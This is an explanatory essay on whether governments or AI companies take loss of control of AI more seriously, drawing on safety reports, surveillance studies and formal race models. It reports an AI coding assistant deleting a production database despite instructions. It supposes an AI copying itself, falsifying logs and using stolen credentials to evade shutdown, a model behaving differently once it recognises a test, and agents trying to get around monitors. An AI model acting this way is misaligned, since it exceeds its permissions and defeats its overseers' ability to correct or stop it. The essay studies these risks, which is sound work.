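# Do state funders care more or less than companies about losing control of AI?

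## What does it mean for a government or a company to care about losing control of AI?

Governments fund advanced AI, buy it for their ministries and armies, and regulate the companies that develop it. Like those companies, they face a risk that researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Observers disagree about whether governments or companies take this risk more seriously. Some expect rulers, especially autocrats, to value command too much to build a machine that might not obey them. Others expect military rivalry and secrecy to lead states to take risks that a company would hesitate to take. Nobody can directly observe what a large organisation cares about, so the answer depends heavily on what one accepts as evidence and which danger one has in mind.

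### One accident and its variations

In 2025 an AI coding assistant wiped a production database, which holds the live records behind a piece of software, although its instructions explicitly forbade any changes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research group Apollo Research, uses the case to compare two definitions that came out of broad consultation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The assistant ignored a direction, so the accident arguably counts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires one or more systems to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining it either extremely costly or impossible. The deleted database falls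 well short of that, since people could stop the assistant.

Suppose the assistant had also copied itself to rented servers, falsified the activity logs, and used a stolen password to keep working after the engineers revoked its access. That would be loss of control on either definition. If instead a resentful employee had ordered the deletion, it would be misuse, because the system would have done what the employee wanted. And if the assistant had confused two file names, deleted the wrong file and stopped when told to, that would be an ordinary malfunction, which is easy to contain.

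Loss of control can overlap with other categories of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, separate from malicious use, but they point out that somebody could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape control. They worry more often about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned system might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep going. The EU definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among several possible sources of loss of control. Stix and colleagues think an ordinary fault could cause it if the system has wide enough access.

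They also propose a scale for loss of control. "Deviation" covers accidents like the deleted database, up to about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapt from a US government assessment of national emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control means events on the order of human extinction. In 130 works, they found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost.

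Officials may mean different things by "loss of control". One who dismisses the risk may be thinking of extinction, while another who claims to manage it may be thinking of deleted files. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date". Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that use the term for an adversary seizing a weapon, stolen information and mishaps in air combat. A general could promise to prevent all of these without having considered whether an AI system might stop obeying instructions.

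### Control of what?

The word "control" is just as confusing. An official may use it to mean people's control over an AI system, which is the sense at issue here, but may also mean a ruling party's control over society or a country's independence from foreign technology.

A state can have any one of these without the others. For example, a government could run a censorship model, trained at home on domestic chips, that its own engineers could not reliably switch off. It could also depend on an imported model that its staff can easily shut down.

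In China, the first two meanings overlap. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, find that control over politically sensitive content has driven the country's binding AI rules so far. They also describe a fear that AI could escape human control and "therefore the party's". If so, a party that wants to control society also has a reason to want AI it can control. But the wish for social control can also weaken a government's control of AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) discusses how artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) could strengthen state surveillance, partly by automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. Each decision a ministry automates in this way extends its power over citizens and leaves fewer officials in a position to notice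 when the system goes wrong.

Control can mean independence, and Chinese policy documents often use "secure and controllable" in this sense. The US government has the same concern. The Pentagon joined private investors in putting $2.15 billion into the metals company Korea Zinc because of concern that China could restrict access to critical materials, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Such spending may be prudent, but it doesn't show whether anyone can restrain an AI system.

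### Who pays and who builds

A state funder is a government, army, state fund or state-owned body that pays for AI development through grants, contracts, procurement or ownership. US federal agencies put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Private investors put fourteen times as much, $285.9 billion, into American AI in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain.

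Most of the American contract money is military. According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the Pentagon holds 1,319 of 1,743 federal AI contracts and 98.9% of their potential value, or $90.7 billion. All the other agencies together share about $1 billion. Potential value is what the contracts could eventually pay, so it isn't directly comparable to the $20.4 billion. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* traces the concentration back to at least 2024, when agencies were also moving from short experimental contracts to multi-year ones.

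China relies more on state investment funds. Private investors put only $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025. Government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to a Quartz article on the Stanford index.

Governments also take shares in companies. Mint counts 43 American deals for equity or warrants since the start of Donald Trump's second term, worth around $30 billion, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. In the biggest chip deal, the US government bought 9.9% of Intel. AI developers may follow. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated the idea of leading AI companies giving US sovereign funds a 5% stake.

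State laboratories are the remaining channel, and they have fallen behind companies in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the largest known public AI supercomputer, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It also reports that since 2019 performance has grown 2.7-fold a year for the leading company machines and 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities. Companies now sometimes fund state programmes. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker AMD are contributing more than $1 billion to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for AI in science, while the federal budget is expected to provide $100 million, according to the Russian-language news report *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу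 Трампа* (2026).

Private companies still develop most AI models. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 87 of 95 notable models in 2025 and academia produced one. "Notable" is a broader category than frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and "industry" includes Chinese firms, some of which may well be partly state-owned. Still, comparing states with companies usually means comparing a buyer or part-owner with a developer.

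A developer chooses how to train a model and can stop training partway through. A buyer can write conditions into a contract or refuse delivery, but it normally first sees the system after training is over. If a defence ministry has never halted a training run, that is most likely because it has never been in charge of one.

### Four signs of concern

Nobody can directly measure how worried a government or company is, so we have to rely on outward signs. Some of these signs are harder to fake than others because they require greater sacrifices.

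Public statements require almost no commitment. A minister can call loss of control a grave danger without giving anything up, and a colleague who privately thinks the danger absurd could give the same speech. Sending a delegate requires only slightly more. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China and the main allies of the United States, nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but the report carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

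Non-binding guidance takes more work, because officials and engineers have to agree on a text that others can later compare with their actions. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but Chinese developers can ignore it without breaking the law. The close equivalent for companies is a frontier safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, who add that most such risk management is still voluntary.

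Breaking a binding rule can lead to punishment. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must identify, respond to and report. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are, but it has not passed, so it counts as a statement. The content of a rule matters too. A strict law on political speech in chatbots shows that a government can make AI companies obey, but not whether it cares about being able to shut AI systems down.

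The strongest sign that a government or company cares is that it gives up money, speed or military advantage for safety. An army might cancel a working weapon because its operators cannot reliably recall it, or a company might hold back a finished model for safety while a rival sells one. Neither would do this if it were indifferent. The size of the sacrifice depends on the circumstances, since a month's delay may hurt a company in a close race far more than a ministry with no competitor.

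Even actions that hurt a company can have motives other than concern about losing control of AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent months of 2026 in a damaging dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Because the dispute was about permitted uses, it is mainly evidence of concern about misuse.

### Why the comparison is hard

Governments can write rules for other people, which companies mostly cannot do. A legislature can require AI developers to report incidents with little burden on the government itself, especially if its own army is exempt. Counting laws would therefore overstate how much governments care compared with companies. A fairer measure is what a government requires of the AI systems it buys or runs.

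Outsiders can seldom tell how much work goes into keeping military AI under control. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy is public, but much of the work under it is classified, including tests that would show whether operators can override a system. Civilian safety work may also be hidden. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. When outsiders see no safety work, they therefore can't tell whether careful work is being done in secret or none is being done.

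Companies publish more, but with customers in mind. A warning that a new model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. Companies are not becoming more open, either. A commentary from Fudan University notes that average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, and Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are the least transparent. Both findings concern disclosure in general, including training data and model size, so a low score does not prove that a firm neglects safety, though it does mean that outsiders have to take more on trust.

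How cautiously an actor behaves also depends on how likely it thinks loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues describe experts who think loss of control implausible and others who think it could end in extinction, and officials presumably differ as widely. Suppose two defence ministries would both accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster for the same military gain. The first puts the real chance at one in a thousand and goes ahead, while the second puts it at one in twenty and stops. Only the second looks cautious, but both have the same risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given harm that an actor will accept in return for a given gain. Reckless conduct can therefore come from not believing in the risk or from not caring about it. Evidence might change the behaviour of an actor that doubts the risk, but it would do little to change the behaviour of one that doesn't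 care.

Finally, "the government" is many agencies with different aims. In early September 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic." A day later the Pentagon official Emil Michael announced that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). That label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, and Anthropic lost its legal fight to shed it later the same month (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Commerce Department was preparing to name Anthropic among more than two dozen "national champions", which would get faster export licences and access to federal financing (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*). The champions programme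 is about exports, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about terms of use, so neither label is a judgement on whether anyone could shut down the company's models. When American agencies disagree about that, the Pentagon's view will carry the most weight in procurement, because it holds nearly all of the potential contract value.

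## Why might governments refuse to build AI they cannot control?

One reason to expect caution from governments is that their leaders could lose power to an AI system they cannot control. A ruler who wants to achieve anything must first stay in power, and an AI system with its own goals could compete for that power. The ruler might then lose office, freedom and life, whereas a shareholder in the company that built the system would lose an investment. So a ruler should ask whether an AI system will obey before asking how much it can do.

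### The subordinate in the palace

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, the historian Yuval Noah Harari bases this argument on how autocrats have lost power. He points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He concludes that autocrats most fear a subordinate who becomes more powerful than they are and whom they don't know how to control. A very capable AI system with access to a government's files and messages would be such a subordinate. Harari doubts that it would need force, because where one paranoid man makes all the decisions, manipulating him is enough to control the state. He advises such rulers not to "rush to embrace AI."

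The same manipulation would achieve less in a country with many centres of power. Harari argues in another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, that an AI system that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. If he is right, autocrats have more to fear from a misaligned system than elected leaders do.

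The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that a ruler's usual tools would also fail against an AI rival. A dictator can jail a disloyal general and promote a loyal one. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, feels neither fear nor gratitude, and it might relocate or copy itself faster than the police could act. Veitch thinks any loyalty it displayed would be simulated, and he expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. But he asserts, without really showing, that such agents will prove impossible to align. Engineers can retrain a model, which gives them a kind of control that dictators don't have over their generals.

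Whether rulers have more to lose than shareholders depends on the size of the disaster. Someone who puts $1 million into an AI company can lose only that $1 million, even if the company's system does $1 billion worth of damage. Limited liability is no help in a catastrophe that kills everybody, so in that case a chief executive has as much to lose as a president. But suppose an AI system paralysed a country's police and payment networks for two weeks before engineers stopped it. The company might go bankrupt, but most of its investors would still have their other holdings, while a dictator might lose power before the two weeks were over. Fear for the regime should therefore make rulers especially careful about what Stix and colleagues call "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage without ending humanity.

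After visiting China in 2023, Elon Musk said he had made this argument to Chinese leaders in person, telling them that an overwhelmingly powerful digital superintelligence developed there would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government" (The Korea Times, 2023). He reportedly met Ding Xuexiang, the Communist Party's sixth-ranking official, among others (MIT Technology Review, *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip*, 2023). Musk later said the warning "resonated" because no government wants a superintelligence to unseat it, according to the South China Morning Post.

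This is Musk's own account, and he has a car factory in Shanghai and admitted to "some vested interests in China". Edgerton reports that the US congressman Mike Gallagher doubted Beijing would be a constructive partner and pointed to its use of technology to control the Uighur population. Both men could be right, since an official who agreed with Musk that AI must never threaten the party could also have approved the surveillance cameras in Xinjiang.

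### Why an elected government might refuse too

An elected leader who loses control of an AI system will probably be voted out rather than killed. Still, governments of every kind claim the sole right to use force on their territory, so they have the same reason to forbid a machine that attacks people without orders as to forbid a private army. They are also responsible for public safety. After a disaster, voters and courts will want to know who approved the system, and a minister can't sell her stake and leave as a shareholder can.

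Veitch gives the example of AI agents that challenge state authority directly. Some now run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls, and can manage money and computing resources by themselves. A government that wanted to stop one might find no owner to arrest and no single server to seize. But Veitch also thinks that states are bringing the danger on themselves by buying AI for surveillance, tax, health care and defence. He quotes a Palantir executive's ambition, in 2021, for the data company to become "the US government's central operating system". A government that adopts such software one office at a time may never face a single decision about handing over control, and so may never have an obvious occasion to refuse.

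Officials' caution may also hold governments back. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a study of automation in nuclear forces, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) thought it unlikely that "risk-averse government bureaucracies" would lead the way in using machine learning for high-risk tasks. At the time, attackers could fool machine learning systems with doctored data, and the systems sometimes learned behaviour that their designers had not intended. These faults were obvious, and American defence experts understood them fairly well, which made the technology easier to refuse. Officials may find it harder to refuse a system that works nearly all the time, even if its rare failures are much worse.

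### Would a dictator rather trust a machine or a general?

A ruler who turns down an AI system must give the job to people, who may be the greater threat. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that nearly all types of regime have reasons to want military AI. Democracies want to put fewer soldiers at risk. Autocracies don't trust their people, so they find it attractive to hand some military decisions to algorithms. Harari's emperors were murdered by human subordinates, which is a reason to fear a powerful new subordinate but also a reason to replace the human ones with AI.

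*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), an essay by the researcher Heather Roff on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, explains the attraction in more detail. Roff draws on a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which a leader survives by giving money, posts and status to a "winning coalition", the people whose support he can't do without. A dictator who rules by violence must include the people who carry it out. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, would not need to be paid and would not change sides. With enough of them, a dictator could stop rewarding his enforcers and could also intimidate the rest of the coalition.

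A reader's comment under the essay describes a nearer-term version, in which riot-control robots might still need much remote human supervision. But the operators could be fewer than the forces they replaced, and they could work unarmed in fewer places, where a few armed loyalists could manage many operators.

Rulers already organise their armed forces so that officers can't easily combine against them, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. A common method is to set up a second guard to watch the first. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime that fears a coup by its military elite might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents can control them. This would give the ruler more control over his officers, but it would also leave fewer people able to intervene if the machine malfunctioned. A ruler who feared both a coup and a malfunction might apply the second-guard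 method to machines by buying AI models from competing suppliers, so that no single model controlled everything.

A government might even give up some control on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues note that states may automate their nuclear launch procedures, or threaten to, because they believe it would give them a coercive advantage. An enemy can't hope to frighten a machine into holding fire, as it might a president. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) return to the idea that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. A leader who wanted this advantage would value the system partly because it was hard to call back.

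Past experience with military automation may also mislead rulers. Horowitz and colleagues mostly discuss systems that follow hand-written if-then rules. These systems cope badly with unfamiliar situations, but their programmers know their rules. A modern model learns its behaviour in training, and nobody can simply read its goals from its code. A general whose air defences have followed their rules for thirty years may trust a trained model as much, without good reason.

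It is less clear that autocrats automate more than democracies do. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 militaries, including the American military, have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different regimes. It finds that the systems' recurring features, including overreliance on automation, do not correspond neatly to regime type.

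Machines have not yet replaced human enforcers either. Iran's government had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but they didn't prevent the country's largest protests since 1979, in January 2026. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, Journal of Democracy, 2026) reports that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. A dictator who depended on AI alone would probably fall for now, so one who declined to automate his security forces would be giving up only a possible future advantage.

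### How would the ruler find out?

A ruler may want control but not notice that he has lost it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how this happens with surveillance in China. Beijing judges local officials by how well they keep order, so they have an incentive to suppress alerts and underreport incidents when it demands stability, and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may also overstate its reliability. The central leadership then receives figures that indicate order while disorder grows.

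Their subject is AI that watches citizens, but officials would have much the same incentives if an AI system stopped obeying its operators. For example, a provincial police chief might find that his new dispatch system has twice overridden an operator's command. Reporting this would mean admitting that he bought a dangerous product, and it might embarrass the superior who recommended it. He could instead restart the system, write nothing down and keep his job, and the next province would buy the same product.

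The people who operate a ruler's systems can also use them for their own ends. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to a protest about their frozen deposits. Local officials reportedly stopped them by switching their health codes to red. The codes were part of a national system for controlling covid, and a red one could confine a person to home. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the episode to show that officials could use an apparently neutral system for political convenience. It also shows that an engineer's guarantee that a system obeys orders is of little use to a ruler who can't be sure who is giving them.

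Testing a model's politics would not solve the problem. If a ministry asked a model 10,000 questions about Taiwan, party history and the leadership, and got the approved answer every time, it would learn only how the model answers political questions during a test. The model could still be misaligned. It might have unintended goals unrelated to politics, or it might recognise the test and behave differently afterwards. A perfect score could even increase the danger if the ministry gave the model wider access because of it. Harari thinks that an algorithmic takeover is easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy, and that all it still requires is enough trust in the algorithm among "the people higher up".

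An engineer at a company may also hesitate to report a fault in the week before a launch. But a company in an open society faces scrutiny from journalists and courts, and its former employees can speak publicly. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a similar point about democracies, where protest and open argument reveal mistakes that an autocrat's subordinates would hide. So although an autocrat may have the strongest motive to keep AI under control, he may also have the worst information about whether he has succeeded.

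### Trading one mistake for another

Even honest officials would have to decide how much error to accept. A system that looks for threats gives each person or message a risk score, and somebody must set the score above which it raises an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more real threats but also flags more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and they argue that better AI can shift the trade-off but not eliminate it.

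The rarity of real threats makes the choice harder. In one of their examples, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch nine or all ten. It will also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. Suppose the government raises the threshold until there are only 100 false alarms, and the system now catches five of the ten threats. The police can then follow up every alarm, but the system misses the other five.

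In practice, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, the Chinese government swings between the two mistakes, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Officials tighten controls around politically sensitive moments, public anger builds, and Beijing abruptly loosens the controls. Their main example is the end of the zero-covid policy. After nearly three years of strict lockdowns, protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. They acknowledge that economic and administrative strain also contributed, so the reversal only loosely supports a theory about alarm thresholds.

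The same arithmetic would apply to a government monitoring its own AI systems. Suppose a ministry's AI agents take a million actions a day, and ten of these are attempts to get around a restriction. A monitor with 99% accuracy would raise about 10,000 alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, a full day's work for about a hundred people. The ministry could hire those people, slow the agents down or raise the threshold for an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe this trade-off, in which human checks prevent some errors but take away the speed and scale that made automation attractive.

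Monitoring machines has one political advantage over monitoring people, because AI agents will not stage protests if they have to wait five minutes for approval. A regime that worries about public anger can therefore tolerate many more false alarms about its software than about its citizens. False alarms still cause delays, and whether the regime accepts them depends on how much it fears the attempts to evade control that a looser monitor would miss.

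### Fear of the wrong kind of disorder

A government can be very afraid of AI and still neglect the danger of losing control of it, because it is focused on a different danger. At the time of Musk's visit, China had published draft rules for generative AI that banned terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred and "other content that may disrupt economic and social order". Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has also required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization", and to update the filing when the system changes. These rules deal with what AI might lead people to think and do. A chatbot that gave politically acceptable answers while secretly copying itself to a foreign server would comply with the ban on disruptive content.

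Political fears can crowd out other fears about AI because a regulator has a limited number of specialists who can examine a model. If a minister might lose his post over a chatbot's remark about the leadership, and nobody has yet lost one over a chatbot that resisted shutdown, the specialists will check for such remarks instead of resistance to shutdown. Companies will then train their models to pass those checks.

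But the tools of political control could also be useful for safety. The algorithm registry already gives officials a list of important systems and the companies responsible for them, and a major update can prompt a security review. Adding a test for loss of control to an existing review would be much easier than creating a licensing system. Whether officials do this depends on whether they see a runaway system as a political threat. Musk says he tried to persuade them that it is one.

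### What the same instinct could pay for

Surveillance states have money, staff and long experience in looking for signs of disloyalty. They could use some of these resources to monitor AI. In April 2026 three American specialists travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), published shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, describes the trip. Elmgren presented technical methods such as layered monitoring, research into a model's internal workings, and the use of AI to help oversee other AI. Kelly, a former FBI agent, presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting warning signs before they develop into a crisis.

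Three advocates say they had substantive conversations with Chinese officials, researchers and industry representatives, and found a basis for structured dialogue. They were not representing a government, so their account is evidence of Chinese interest but not of Chinese spending. They also mention a Wall Street Journal profile of the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

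A centralised government may also be able to shut down AI systems quickly. The Chinese leadership loosened its nationwide zero-COVID policy within weeks of the 2022 protests, and it could presumably order data centres to switch off faster than an American agency could defend such an order in court. A few hours might matter a great deal if an AI system were spreading from server to server. But the same government had kept the policy for nearly three years while grievances accumulated. A fast shutdown only helps if someone tells the leadership about the problem in time.

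Political alliances could also slow the decision. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on dictatorships, suggests that AI may give a leader new allies against established elites. Xi Jinping has placed oversight of the sector under a commission led by one of his closest allies. The state has also promoted AI companies that follow his priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If these companies became an important base of support, halting their best system would hurt the leader's own allies. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this will go. The Chinese leadership has shown that it will discipline technology companies to keep their owners obedient, but this is weaker evidence of whether it would do so because an AI system disobeyed.

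### Obedience or delay

Almost every government wants AI that obeys, but far fewer may be willing to go without a useful system because it might not obey. Suppose a model doubles the number of suspects a police ministry finds, but in one trial out of 200 it keeps working for several minutes after an order to stop. Two ministers who signed the same declaration that AI must remain under human control could still respond differently. One might leave the model running while engineers fix the fault, while the other might switch it off until they finish and accept fewer arrests in the meantime.

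Only the second minister's behaviour supports the prediction that governments will refuse to build AI they can't control. The evidence to look for is therefore a delivery that a government delayed or cancelled, citing doubts about control at the time. If it didn't give that reason, the cause might be a shortage of chips or money. It would also help to know whether the people who test a system can block its purchase, and whether they ever have. A government that took the danger seriously would practise switching off systems in use, since an untested shutdown procedure may fail when needed.

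How a government treats people who report failures would also be revealing. If the police chief with the faulty dispatch system is promoted for reporting it, other police chiefs will report faults in their own systems. The rules would also have to cover the army and the security services, where a powerful system would help a ruler most but also put him in the most danger if it stopped obeying him.

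## Why might rivalry and secrecy make governments take more risk?

A government may build an AI system that it fears could disobey, because it is even more afraid that a rival will build one first. A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows when the second fear outweighs the first.

Suppose an actor can move now or wait. If it moves, it loses control of its AI system with probability p, which would do it harm L. If it waits, a rival beats it with probability q, which would do it harm R. The expected harm is pL from moving and qR from waiting, so an actor that wants to minimize expected harm to itself will move whenever p is below qR/L.

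In these examples, q is 0.4. A company with an L of 1 and an R of 0.5 accepts up to a 20% chance of losing control. A state has more at stake, both from losing control and from defeat. If its L is 10 and its R is 8, it accepts up to 32%. If it could live with defeat, so that R is only 2, it accepts up to 8%. Losing control is ten times as bad for the state as for the company in both cases, but the state accepts more risk than the company in the first case and less in the second. With q fixed, the risk an actor accepts depends on the ratio of R to L, whether the actor is a state or a company.

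The argument that rulers will be careful because AI could overthrow them is only about L. A dictator who expects a foreign conqueror to kill him has an R about as large as his L, so with the same q he would accept a 40% risk. A start-up founder would accept the same risk if the company would go bankrupt after either causing a disaster or losing the race.

### When waiting doesn't help

An actor who waits could still be harmed if the rival lost control of its own system and the damage crossed borders, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose the rival runs the same risk p, and its accident would also cause the waiting actor a loss of L. The expected loss from waiting is then q × (pL + (1 − p)R), and the highest acceptable risk becomes qr/(1 − q + qr), where r is R/L.

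| Illustrative actor | L | R | Highest risk accepted if waiting is safe | Highest risk accepted if the rival runs the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 25% |
| State that defeat would ruin | 10 | 8 | 32% | 35% |
| State that could live with defeat | 10 | 2 | 8% | 12% |

Rivalry makes all three actors somewhat bolder. If the rival is certain to move and no more careful, waiting leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged and may let the rival win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds this effect in a formal model of competition to build artificial general intelligence, where players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that players who skip safety work develop faster and save money but bear the risk alone, so anyone who waits stays safe. That assumption fits a company whose faulty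 product would ruin only itself better than it fits an AI system that could escape into other countries' networks.

The value of q can change too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Suppose one state's crash programme raises its rival's fear of defeat (q) from 0.1 to 0.4. If the rival's L is 10 and its R is 8, the risk it will accept rises from 8% to 32%. The first state may then cite the rival's recklessness as a reason to hurry.

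### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, which is the dictator's position in the example above.

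In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, where 1 means no risk of disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds another team winning, and μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε gains about ε × se/μ because it is more likely to win, and loses about ε/n because it is more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. When μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams choose total safety, but five teams have a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity among the five cuts that chance to 20%.

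The model doesn't distinguish between governments and companies. With μ at 1, two fully hostile states and five companies with an enmity of 0.4 both face a 50% chance of disaster. So the model predicts that states will be more reckless only if they hate losing to each other so much more than companies do that it makes up for there being fewer of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows everything. A leader who knows a rival is close behind takes more risk to stay ahead. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. With less enmity and a smaller μ, openness can be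 safer than privacy, so the result doesn't support secrecy in general.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that the highest score always wins in this model. Research involves luck, so in their version the weaker of two states sometimes wins, with a probability that depends on a number m that they call decisiveness. If one state's net performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 52% when m is 1 and 99% when m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners gains a state little, and the race is usually safer. In one simulation with high enmity, private capabilities were more dangerous than public ones until m reached about 6, after which the order reversed. Openness therefore helps most in the early years of a technology, when results are uncertain.

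Their model also covers differences between governments. They expect democracies to mind a disaster more than autocracies do, partly because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. If that is right, races between autocracies are the most dangerous, and a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But they built this difference into the model as an assumption, so the model can't be evidence for it.

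Falling behind may or may not lead states to take more risks. In the private version of this model, the least capable states take the fewest precautions, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the tendency its title describes. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, finds that a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

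These results depend on strong simplifications. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each state has a fixed budget and is in the race from the start, although most states have never tried to build a nuclear weapon. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own, in *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of an earlier version. They also mention that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, which the original model did not predict.

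### A race that defeats itself

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a national race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They grant advocates of such a race the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

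A race between states to build AI that gives one of them an overwhelming military advantage could create three dangers. A state that saw a rival about to gain that advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres. If the project survived, its builders might lose control of a system stronger than any army. And if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and parliament.

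The second danger matters most here. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved very rapidly, perhaps because AI systems took over AI research. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up. But rapid improvement would also leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control, and the old methods might stop working. So anyone who raises their estimate of R because they expect a sudden leap should also raise their estimates of p and L.

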